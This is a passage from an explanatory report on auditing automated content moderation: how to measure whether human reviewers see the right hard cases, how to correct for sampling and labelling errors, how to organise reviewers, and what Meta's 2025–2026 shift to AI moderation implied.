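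Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A platform could push its hard-case share close to 100% by reviewing only the few posts it is most certain are hard, but its reach would fall sharply. It could raise reach by reviewing far more posts without choosing them any better. Reach also counts an insult seen by 12 people the same as a threat seen by a million, so the platform should also calculate a version weighted by views.

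A high change rate, meaning that reviewers change many of the software's decisions, may show that they are being sent its mistakes or that they are careless. A reviewer who chose between "remove" and "leave up" by coin toss would change about half of all decisions. Measuring errors prevented per hour distinguishes the two, but it doesn't count careful work on contested cases, and it falls when the software improves.

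The platform also shouldn't aim for a hard-case share of 100%, because some reviews are easy but legally required, and others confirm action against severe threats. The dashboard should list these separately so that they don't look like routing mistakes.

### Why reviewed cases can't stand for the rest

In the example, the software was clearly wrong on 16% of the reviewed items. A platform that took this as its overall error rate would greatly overestimate how often the software is wrong. If 12 of the 20 hard cases in the automated sample were clear mistakes and the other eight were contested, the software makes about 7,600 clear mistakes in 1,010,000 decisions, an error rate of 0.75%. But a platform that counted only the mistakes in the reviewed stream would underestimate the total, because it would find only 1,600 of the 7,600.

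Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for evaluating a new system come from the decisions of the system it is meant to improve.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed that 83.7% of the posts flagged by the social network's moderation service were unsafe. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the service had flagged only 22.2% of the unsafe ones. Checking only flagged posts would not have revealed how many it missed.

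The second figure is uncertain. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that 2.7% of random Bluesky posts were unsafe. Both studies report the same 83.7% figure, which suggests they used the same sample. If they did, the service caught 6 of 27 unsafe posts, and its true recall could be from about 11% to 41%. Even at 41%, it would miss more than half of unsafe posts.

Accuracy figures can also make reviewers look worse than software. On Bluesky, labels that involve human oversight had lower precision, at 75.5%, than automated labels. The two groups of labels cover different kinds of posts, so reviewers may have had harder decisions to make.

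Comparing reviewed and unreviewed posts with the same score may not correct for the selection, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains. The correction works only if the platform has data on everything that affects both whether a post gets reviewed and what the right answer is. Suppose a woman reports a harmless-looking message because she knows that the sender has been following her. The sender's behavior led to the review and makes a violation more likely, but the score doesn't reflect it. A random sample avoids this problem because only chance determines which posts are in it.

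Retraining only on reviewed posts can make the software's blind spots permanent. The old model gave the "raccoons" post a score near zero, so no reviewer saw it, and the new model gets no example of the code. If the platform labels unreviewed posts as harmless to fill the gap, it trains the new model to repeat the old model's mistake. Violations are also much more common in the review band than elsewhere, so a model trained only on reviewed posts will tend to score ordinary posts too high.

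Software can't reliably find these errors by checking its own training data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) studied a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which wrong labels were frequent and followed a pattern. A model trained on the labels learned the pattern and gave wrong answers with confidence, so measuring the error rate required people.

Adding audited posts to the training data helps, as long as the platform keeps their weights. The platform should label contested posts with a probability instead of a yes or no, since *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) shows that classifiers trained on probabilities are more accurate than those trained on majority votes.

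Lykouris and Weng object to setting aside a fixed share of reviewers' time for labelling, because a fixed share can't adapt to changes in the number of posts and may waste capacity. That is a good argument for choosing most training examples in other ways, but the platform still needs the random sample for measurement.

### Finding rare errors with fewer reviews

The random sample of 2,000 automated decisions contained only 20 hard cases, so the panel spent nearly all its effort on easy posts. *Stratified sampling* reduces this waste. The platform divides the posts into groups, samples the suspicious groups more heavily and corrects for the uneven sampling when it adds up the results.

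Suppose a second model disagrees with the software on 50,000 of the 1,000,000 posts, and these include 8,000 of the 10,000 hard cases. The platform audits 1,000 posts on which the two disagree and 1,000 on which they agree.

| Group | Posts | Audited | Hard cases found | Estimated total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models disagree | 50,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 8,000 |
| Models agree | 950,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,900 |

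The estimate of 9,900 is close to the true number, and the panel has 162 hard cases to study instead of 20. The margin of error falls from about 4,400 hard cases to 2,900. A simple random sample would need about 4,400 posts to reach the same margin. If the platform left out the weights, it would conclude that 8% of automated decisions were hard, eight times the true share.

Each hard case found in the second group stands for 950 posts, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate noticeably. The group is worth sampling even though the panel finds few hard cases there, because it contains the posts that both models confidently get wrong, and the panel would not find them in any other part of the audit.

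Pinterest uses a finer version of this method to measure prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a post's chance of selection roughly proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every viewed post some chance of selection. The system then divides each result by the post's chance of selection, so the risk score affects which posts it samples but not the expected prevalence estimate.

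In three policy areas, this produced 6 to 11.4 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. If the risk score gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased. In a simulation with a badly degraded score, the confidence interval widened by 63% while the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%.

Relying too heavily on the score can widen the interval, though. In another simulation with 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few low-scoring violations then carried very large weights.

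Some violations are so rare that a day's sample contains none. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem at Facebook, where some types of violation made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the posts left after automatic removal. Reviewers labelled only about 1,000 posts per policy a day. A common method that repeatedly resamples the labelled posts gives an estimated rate of zero when the sample contains no violations.

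Torabi and colleagues instead divided posts into five to ten score ranges and assumed a small amount of prior evidence for both outcomes in each range. They combined the ranges, weighting each by its number of posts, and reported an upper limit. Simple random samples call for the same caution, because if none of 1,000 sampled posts breaks a rule, the true rate could still be about 0.37%, or 3,700 violations in a million posts.

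### Estimating reviewers' own mistakes

A panel's majority vote treats every panelist as equally reliable. *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system Facebook built to avoid this assumption. The system jointly estimates each reviewer's error rates, the true answer for each post and the overall rate of violations.

CLARA can do this without an answer key because several people review the same posts. A reviewer who often contradicts reliable colleagues is probably making mistakes, so CLARA gives that person's decisions less weight. The new weights change its estimates of the true answers, which then change its estimates of everyone's reliability. The system samples many possible combinations of answers and error rates to find those that best fit the reviewers' decisions. It can also treat a classifier's score as another reviewer's opinion.

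In an invented example, 20% of similar posts are violations. Ana catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts. Ben and Carl each catch 70% and wrongly flag 20%. Ben and Carl call a post a violation, and Ana disagrees. If their mistakes are independent, the relative weight of "violation" is 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0049, and that of "no violation" is 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0314. The chance that the post is a violation is therefore only about 14%, even though the majority called it one.

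In Facebook's tests, CLARA gave unbiased estimates of violation rates with accurate confidence intervals, even when the quality of reviewers changed. It also saved reviews by requesting another only when its confidence was too low. According to the team's summary, *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation of human decisions* (2020), this took up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting in one working system.

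The original version did not account for reviewers making more mistakes on some posts than on others. Its successor, Theodon, lets each reviewer's accuracy vary with the classifier's score. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues tested it in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (2022) on labelled sentences from film reviews, among other data. With three labels per sentence, the calibration error was 0.136 for majority voting and 0.066 for Theodon.

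One annotator in that test recognised positive sentences better when the classifier gave them high scores, but was also more likely to mislabel negative ones. If moderators behave the same way, they will tend to miss the same low-scoring violations as the software, so an audit that assumed a constant error rate would underestimate the number of these violations.

Both systems assume that each post has one true answer. On a contested post, they would treat a considered minority view as a mistake and lower the rating of the reviewer who held it. They also can't detect a mistake that every reviewer makes, because it causes no disagreement. If no reviewer knows what "raccoons" means, for example, CLARA will assign high confidence to the label "harmless".

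To catch shared mistakes, Pinterest compares reviewers' decisions with a *gold set* of posts labelled by its specialists. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) treats low agreement among reviewers as a sign of an ambiguous rule or poor training, and high agreement on a wrong answer as a sign that they have all misunderstood the rule in the same way.

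### Using language models to label the sample

Cheaper labels would make larger audits possible. Pinterest replaced the three-person majority vote in its prevalence measurements with a language model, and Tian and colleagues report that this made labelling more than 30 times cheaper. Dobi and colleagues say that studies once run monthly or quarterly now run daily.

For rare violations, even a small rate of false alarms can ruin the measurement. If a labeller catches a share *r* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless posts, and the true rate is θ, then:

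Measured rate = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

With a true rate of 0.1% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. Missing 10% of the violations matters much less, since it lowers the result by only a tenth. If the platform knows both error rates, it can calculate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*), where *f* is the false alarm rate and *r* is the share of violations caught. Pinterest makes this correction only when false alarms become a significant part of the total. It tracks the error rates by having people check a random part of each day's sample.

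The instructions also have a large effect. On Pinterest's gold set for adult content, GPT-5 with balanced instructions caught 13.5 percentage points more violations than a single non-specialist reviewer, but its false alarm rate was 16.5 points higher. With instructions to minimise false alarms, its false alarm rate was about the same as the reviewer's, but it caught 10.3 points fewer violations than the reviewer. The gold set contains many difficult posts, so false alarms would be less common in ordinary traffic. Still, the instructions to minimise false alarms are better for measuring something rare.

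*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) shows how far off an uncorrected count can be. Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, labelled about 1.25 million comments on news articles and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. Haiku's published error rates imply that about 7.6% were toxic according to the human labels, so the raw count was roughly three times the corrected one.

*Semi-automated estimation of weighted rates for e-commerce catalog quality monitoring* reports a similar result for product listings. Replacing human auditors with a classifier generally produced large biases, but combining the classifier with some human audits gave nearly unbiased estimates.

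Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models so that a change in enforcement doesn't distort the measurement. A platform can use a language model to find posts worth auditing and to measure violation rates. But people still have to decide which cases in the sample are hard, because language models are poor at predicting disagreement and tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

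### How common proxies fail

Many platforms already track figures that can be misleading about whether review is working. Suppose the platform in the example replaces 2,000 of the 3,000 hard cases its reviewers handle with obvious violations. The software then decides those 2,000 hard cases alone and leaves most of them up. Reviewers are as accurate as before on each kind of case.

| Measure | Before | After |
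|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement with the software | 80% | 90% |
| Average handling time | 1.9 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Hours needed for 10,000 reviews | 317 | 217 |
| Decisions automated | 99% | 99% |
| Hard-case share, by items | 30% | 10% |
| Hard-case reach | 23% | 8% |
| Errors prevented per hour | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Reviewers agree with the software more often, work faster and need 100 fewer hours, which they can use to shorten the queue. But they now prevent almost no errors, because they overturn nearly as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

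When reviewers usually agree with the software, the software may be good, the cases may be easy, or the reviewers may be accepting whatever it suggests. Low agreement, which is the same as a high change rate, is just as ambiguous.

The share of appeals that succeed would probably fall after the swap, because few people win an appeal over an obvious violation and an author whose post stayed up has nothing to appeal. The share can also fall because the appeal form is harder to find. User reports have a similar weakness. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the measured prevalence of violations, partly because people don't report harmful content they sought out.

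Shorter handling times can come from better tools, easier cases or less care. The measurement can also be wrong. Makhijani and colleagues explain that Facebook subtracts inactive time from the time a job is on screen, and treats a lack of mouse or keyboard activity as one sign of inactivity. A reviewer who sits still while reading a long thread could therefore appear inactive.

Queue length falls when reviewers work faster, but also when the platform closes old reports unread or sends fewer posts to people. The percentage of automated decisions depends heavily on how much easy material arrives. If spammers post a million copies of the same advert and the software removes them all, the automated share in the example rises from 99.0% to 99.5%, even though the routing hasn't changed.

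Facebook's simulator also counts *jobs actioned*, the reviews that end in a removal or similar action, because Makhijani and colleagues reasonably want to avoid spending too much reviewer time on harmless posts. This count would also rise after the swap, since nearly all the new cases are violations. It also leaves out reviews that restore a post the software wrongly removed.

To run the operation, a manager still needs to know how long the queue is and how long reviews take, but these figures can't show whether the right cases are in the queue.

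### A one-page dashboard

The platform can put the main results on one page, filled in here with the figures from the example.

| Measure | Latest result | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-case share | 30% of items, 63% of minutes | Reach, and hours spent on required reviews |
| Hard-case reach | 23% (16% to 32%) | The ceiling of 37%, and reach weighted by views |
| Change rate | 20% | The panel's view of those changes |
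| Errors prevented per hour | 3.2 | The severity of the errors |
| Software's clear mistakes | 0.75% of all decisions | Wrong removals and missed violations separately |
| Contested cases | 14% of reviewed items, 0.4% of automated decisions | The rules that cause the most splits |
| Oldest waiting job | Age in hours | Reports closed without review |

The page needs a version for each major language and rule, because an average can hide a serious problem. In the short-video system described earlier, the model wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos in the language group where it performed worst, compared with 8.6% overall.

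With three panelists, the monthly audit in the example takes about 200 hours, or 2% of reviewers' time. An audit this size is enough to estimate reach but not to detect small changes. With 2,000 automated decisions in each monthly sample, the share of hard cases would have to roughly double for the platform to reliably detect the rise. Pinterest can detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next, but it labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area.

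If the hard cases that reviewers don't see have scores just outside the review band, the threshold probably needs changing. If reviewers almost never change decisions near one edge of the band, the platform can narrow it there and use the reviewers' time elsewhere. The platform can test a new threshold on some users first. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of violations in each score range from one labelled sample, then applies those rates to the viewing records from many experiments. This method needs no extra labels, but the rates could be wrong if the new threshold changes which kinds of posts fall in each range.

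A rule probably needs rewriting if panelists with the full context keep splitting between the same two answers. After a rule changes, Pinterest's specialists relabel the gold set under the new version. They can then see which answers have changed and avoid marking reviewers wrong for following the old rule.

If the panel agrees and the model is confidently wrong, the model needs retraining, especially if the mistakes cluster around a new topic, code word or language. Before retraining, the platform should rule out a technical fault. Tian and colleagues do this by running the model on both an old, fixed set of posts and newly labelled ones. If it does worse only on the new posts, users have probably changed what they post. If it also does worse on the old ones, the likely cause is a system fault that new training data won't fix.

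## Organising reviewers whose work is mostly hard cases

If a platform acts on its audit and lets software decide more of the easy posts, reviewers see a larger share of hard cases and finish fewer items an hour. In the audit example, hard cases took four minutes and easy ones took one, for an average of 1.9 minutes. If hard cases rise from 30% of reviewed items to 80%, the average rises to 3.4 minutes, and a reviewer's output falls from about 32 items an hour to about 18.

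Reviewers will also disagree more often. Nearly half of the hard cases in the example were contested. If that proportion holds, contested cases will rise from 14% to 37% of reviewed items. Agreement is already a poor measure of reviewers' work on contested cases, and scoring reviewers on it would then penalise careful work far more often.

### Keeping the old quota

Suppose a manager keeps a target of 30 items an hour. Reviewers could meet it in 57 minutes with the old queue. In the new queue, 30 items include 24 hard cases and six easy ones. The easy ones still take six minutes, so reviewers have to do nearly all their hurrying on the hard cases, which are the ones the platform kept them for. They have 54 minutes for those, or two and a quarter minutes each instead of four.

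Hurrying through every case can produce more mistakes than leaving some to the software. Assume again that the software gets 60% of these hard cases right and an unhurried reviewer gets 95%. In an hour, an unhurried reviewer handles about 14 of the 24 hard cases and the software decides the other 10, so about 19 decisions are right. A reviewer who rushes through all 24 would have to get more than 80% of them right to do better.

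A single quota also ignores how much reviewers differ. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, timed 25 professional moderators from Snapchat on short text posts. The fastest averaged 6.6 seconds a post and the slowest 45. Hard cases are also less predictable because the first reviewer doesn't always settle them. Makhijani and colleagues describe jobs that move between queues because no available reviewer knows the right language, and videos that return to the queue for a later review. A target in minutes, set separately for each type of case, would suit this work better than a count of items.

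New reviewers no longer get the simple posts on which they would have learned the rules. Practice seems to improve accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The accuracy of those working without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the third, although weaker participants dropping out may explain some of the rise. A platform can train newcomers on old posts with settled answers, but it has to pay for practice that used to come with ordinary work.

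### Showing reviewers the software's answer

Showing reviewers the software's analysis of a post might speed up hard cases. Calabrese and colleagues tested this with the Snapchat moderators. Each moderator judged 800 posts with no help, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target or as a dehumanising comparison.

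Showing the rule made no difference to speed, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%, without a detectable change in accuracy. That was true even for the posts with deliberately wrong explanations, a tenth of all posts. But the correct explanations came from human annotation, which the researchers had improved by hand, so a weaker automated system might save less time. The researchers also didn't select posts that were difficult for software.

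Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. They gave these sentences to ten groups of people and varied which parts of the AI's work each group saw. People working without the AI's help got 69.3% right. Those who saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had selected as evidence got 73.3% right. No other display produced a detectable improvement.

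Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy from 71% to about 86% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Evidence without a verdict raised accuracy to 79% when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

In the third round, when participants had more practice, showing them evidence no longer helped. Showing everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than giving them no assistance. Professional moderators are probably more like these practised participants than like beginners. But fact-checking differs from applying a platform's rules, and the Snapchat moderators resisted bad explanations. The safest interpretation is that showing a verdict is most dangerous when the software is unsure, as it is in the cases a review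 band selects.

Bad advice may also be harder to resist under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, participants making a final estimate gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 against 0.55). They appeared to give the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. A strict quota could therefore lead reviewers to simply confirm the software's decisions.

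Advice can sometimes correct people's biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge disputes between merchants and customers. Without advice, participants showed five biases towards the more powerful party. Suggestions labelled as AI-generated reduced most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgements, so the result shows how good advice can affect people when it is labelled as AI-generated.

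### Before or after the reviewer decides

A platform can show the automated verdict at the start, show it after the reviewer has made a provisional decision, or withhold it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the first two options on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. The table gives their accuracy on findings that radiologists usually agree about.

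| When the AI's answer appeared | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| With the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| After a provisional diagnosis | 94% | 66% |

Taken at face value, showing the AI's answer first gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong, so it helps overall only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The sampling error is large, so this threshold is a rough guide at best. But in the audit example, the software was clearly wrong on 160 of 300 hard cases, which puts its accuracy far below two-thirds. The same display might have been useful on a queue of easy posts.

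Asking for a provisional diagnosis didn't noticeably slow the radiologists, who averaged about 190 seconds an image either way. But they later revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they had disagreed with the AI. Showing reviewers the AI's verdict only after they have made their own therefore protects their independent judgement but does little to correct them. A platform could get more from the disagreement by sending the case to a second person.

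The order of information also affects ordinary readers. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of consumer reviews influenced people more when they read it before the reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

For hard cases, the evidence favours showing reviewers context and withholding the automated verdict until they have decided. Over 84% of the Reddit moderators surveyed in *Think about it like you're a firefighter* said they at least sometimes left the queue to find more context. They read the surrounding conversation, checked the user's history or looked up earlier decisions, and one searched the web to see whether a book cover was real.

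If the platform shows reviewers the automated verdict after they decide, it should also save their decisions from before and after they see it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes an interface that does this for X-rays, recording a person's diagnosis and confidence before and after the AI's prediction appears. With the same record, a moderation team could count how often reviewers abandon a correct answer, which it can't see from the final decision alone.

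### Violations that reviewers rarely see

In visual search tasks such as screening luggage, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The moderation experiment at Snapchat couldn't detect this effect because 90% of the posts broke the rules. In Fogliato and colleagues' study of veterinary radiologists, only 7% of the possible findings were present, and participants missed 16% to 17% of those even with AI help. But the researchers didn't vary how common the findings were, so rarity may not have caused the misses.

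If moderators, like luggage screeners, miss more targets when targets are rare, the problem will be worst in audits of posts that software has approved. Suppose 0.15% of sampled posts are violations and labellers never flag a harmless post. Labellers who miss 10% of the violations would report a rate of 0.135%. If they miss 30% because violations are so rare, they would report 0.105%, making the platform look safer than it is. In a check of near-certain matches, the rare target they could miss is an innocent image that the software has wrongly matched.

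A platform can test this with posts it already knows the correct decisions for. It could make violations 2% of one group's work and 20% of another's, then compare the share of violations each group misses.

### Distressing material

Automation can reduce the total amount of distressing material that reviewers see while increasing the amount each one sees. In a hypothetical example, 100 reviewers handle 30,000 posts a day, including 3,000 distressing ones, or 30 each. Software then takes over 20,000 posts, including 1,500 distressing ones. If the platform keeps all 100 reviewers, each sees 15 distressing posts a day. If it keeps only 40, each sees about 38, even though total exposure has halved.

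The time spent on each distressing item matters as well as the number of items. If the original 30 took one minute each and the remaining 38 take four, a reviewer goes from half an hour of distressing material a day to two and a half hours. Whether automation reduces reviewers' exposure therefore depends largely on how many reviewers the platform keeps.

People still label examples, audit decisions and take the cases that software can't settle, so the commentator Charles Arthur goes too far in describing AI moderation as "traumatising nobody" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Some of the most severe material is among the easiest to automate, because matching software can block known child abuse images without anyone opening them. Reviewers therefore aren't generally left with only the worst material. Hate speech has been harder to automate.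 *HateBuffer* (2025) cites a 2024 report by X in which software alone handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate.

Research on moderators' health gives reason to worry about the volume of work. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) cites work linking growing workloads to poorer well-being, and a study of burnout among people moderating Reddit communities for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. These studies don't settle whether a reviewer is better off seeing 40 insults or one video of a killing. To find out, a platform has to record the number, severity and duration of each reviewer's exposures and compare them with confidential health surveys. Team averages would hide the few people who take the worst cases every day.

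*HateBuffer* explores altering hateful text before moderators read it. This could soften an obvious insult without affecting the decision. But in a hard case the decision may depend on the exact word, so the reviewer needs a way to see the original.

### One reviewer, several or a specialist

The first human review of a hard case usually achieves much more than the fifth. In another round of the fact-checking experiment, people with access to the AI's evidence got 75.1% of the 280 difficult sentences right, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Each sentence needed one rating, so people got one more correct answer than the AI for about every seven ratings, or about 28 minutes of work at the reported pace of 14.8 ratings an hour.

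Majority voting raised accuracy to 84.5%. If each sentence had about 5.5 ratings, as in the first round, each additional correct answer took about 48 more ratings, or more than three hours. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages, but the difference is large.

Smaller panels also help. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that the majority decision of three trained reviewers scored higher than a single reviewer's decision on a combined measure of precision and recall, by 3.4 points in one policy area and 2.7 in another. Calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same result at a lower cost.

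If each reviewer is independently right 75% of the time, the first two disagree on 37.5% of cases. Only those cases need a third reviewer, so the average case takes 2.375 reviews instead of three. A majority vote raises accuracy to 84%, as in the earlier calculation, so at four minutes a review, each extra correct decision takes about an hour of additional reviewer time. If each reviewer is right only 55% of the time, it takes about four hours.

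A specialist can be cheaper when general reviewers lack the knowledge to decide correctly. Suppose general reviewers get 60% of posts in a certain dialect right, and a specialist gets 95%. The specialist takes six minutes per post instead of four and earns twice as much per minute. For every 100 posts, using the specialist costs an extra 800 minutes of a general reviewer's pay and produces 35 more correct decisions.

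The policy team has to clarify an unclear rule, because neither a panel nor a dialect specialist can fix it. Suppose 200 posts a month depend on the same ambiguous line, and reviewers decide 55% of them as the policy team intended. If the team spends 20 hours clarifying the rule and the share rises to 80%, reviewers make 50 more correct decisions a month. The team doesn't need to do more work in later months unless the rule stops fitting new posts.

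| Arrangement | Extra time per extra correct decision | Source of the figures |
|---|---:|---|
| One person instead of AI | 28 minutes | Calculated from Jain and colleagues |
| Majority vote instead of one person | Over 3 hours | Calculated from Jain and colleagues |
| Up to three reviewers, each 75% accurate | 1 hour | Invented example |
| Up to three reviewers, each 55% accurate | 4 hours | Invented example |
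| Dialect specialist | 23 minutes, adjusted for pay | Invented example |
| Clearer rule | 24 minutes in the first month | Invented example |

The figures suggest starting with one reviewer, then choosing the next step based on why the case is hard. Panels are worth using mainly for serious decisions, where one more correct answer may justify several hours of work.

### Covering every language

Small language teams have less capacity for these arrangements. A panel of three could take up most of the reviewers on a Finnish shift, and the same three people would probably judge every difficult case. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, however few posts arrive. When automation handles the easy posts, a manager may decide the team is underused and cut it, leaving nobody who can read the hard ones.

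Some languages had too few reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that Twitter's reported staffing could meaningfully reduce exposure to hate speech in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) relays employees' complaints that Meta's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. If they are right, the languages in which automated moderation most needs human review may also have the fewest reviewers.

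### Moderators with different aims

Even with enough people, a team may disagree about what to review first. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* surveyed 110 volunteer moderators responsible for more than 400 Reddit communities. Some took the oldest reports first because that seemed fairer. Others took the newest, to deal with trouble as it happened. Some began with posts because more people see them, and others with comments because they were more likely to contain personal attacks. One moderator advised newcomers to put user reports first but started with a queue that included posts caught by filters.

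Bajpai and Chandrasekharan list six aims for judging moderation: urgency, workload, well-being, accuracy, fairness and agreement between moderators. Review value captures urgency well but doesn't account for how long someone has waited or how many distressing posts the reviewer has already seen, so these moderators weren't simply using the queue badly. A platform that imposes one order chooses between these aims for its reviewers.

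A large platform still has good reasons to assign jobs centrally. Almost three-quarters of the surveyed moderators had worked on the same report at the same time as a colleague, and some started from the middle or far end of the queue to avoid this. Some also skipped cases they felt unsure about, leaving them for others. That can be sensible caution for volunteers, but a paid reviewer with an hourly quota would have a reason to skip every hard case.

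Central assignment can keep reviewers from acting on what they notice, though. One moderator said clusters of reports probably pointed to a bigger problem, and another read the whole thread after finding one violation because others were likely nearby. A platform could assign the first case by its own ranking, then let the reviewer claim related posts from the same conversation and allow time for them. It could also let reviewers decline a case if they give a reason, such as an unfamiliar dialect or too many violent videos that day, and use those reasons to decide where it needs specialists or more staff.

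## What happened when Meta and TikTok automated more review

Since 2025, Meta and TikTok have moved a large amount of review from people to software. To judge whether the remaining human review time goes to the right cases, outsiders would need error rates from random samples taken before and after the change, broken down by language and case difficulty. The companies mostly publish averages, headcounts and shares of removals, which can look good even when hard cases are handled badly.

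### Meta's March 2026 announcement

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and more on advanced AI systems to enforce its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of those vendors and describes the new tools as built on large language models. Meta said it would deploy the systems once they consistently outperformed its current methods.

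Meta wanted software to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would spare people some distressing work. It also wanted to use software in areas where offenders constantly change their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. That is a bolder choice, because systems trained on old examples tend to fail on new tactics. Meta said the new systems adapt quickly to code words, emoji meanings and slang, which would help with posts like the "raccoons" one, but it gave no figures for this.

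People would still make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), users in the EU filed 3.8 million complaints about terminated accounts in the first half of 2025. Reviewing those alone, at an assumed three minutes each, would take 190,000 hours, which is about six months of full-time work for 190 people. Meta promised that people would play "a key role" in these decisions, but that doesn't necessarily mean someone will read every appeal.

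The announcement included some early test results:

| Result | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with a rate of mistakes more than 60% lower | Meta's review teams |
| 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details found and countered | Review teams, none of which had caught them |
| Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated celebrities | Apparently, reports before the change |
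| 7% fewer views of adverts with scams and other serious violations | Apparently, views before the wider test |

Only the first result compares software with people on both missed violations and mistakes, and it covers one policy area. The scam figure doesn't include false alarms. None of the tests involved satire, reclaimed slurs or political argument, where context matters most.

### Half of review requests, not 90% of staff

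In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. According to heise's summary, the models were to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also limits the 90% figure to some content types.

Some coverage misreported this as a plan to cut nine in ten review jobs. Hutchinson (2026) makes that claim in the headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, although the article is about the share of review tasks. The piece also omits that the plan is limited to certain content types.

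The share of tasks that software takes over can be very different from the share of staff it replaces. Suppose reviewers get 100 requests, of which 60 take one minute each and 40 take four. If software handles 90% of the quick ones, reviewers get 54% fewer requests, but their work falls by only about a quarter, from 220 minutes to 166.

Another 90% figure from Meta adds to the confusion because it refers to risk reviews of new features, not users' posts. Connecticut Public's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that in 2025 the company planned to automate these reviews and give product teams more say in 90% of cases.

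Meta has cut moderators, though by much less than 90% where it publishes numbers. Social Media Today reports that its moderation staff for the EU fell 23%, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs companywide that spring, or 10% of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees.

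The Financial Times' sources said the automation would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta said its reason was quality, not cost. Some employees thought Meta was rolling out the automation too fast and had too few measures of how well it was working. Meta disputed this too.

### What employees reported in November

In November, the Guardian published accounts from unnamed Meta employees who described "skeleton teams". Summaries of these accounts differ on how small the teams were. Harrison Dupré writes that some had two-thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. One employee repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

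The employees said the software missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said users had more trouble getting mistakes fixed, even if they knew someone at the company. If that is right, Meta has made it harder to correct mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

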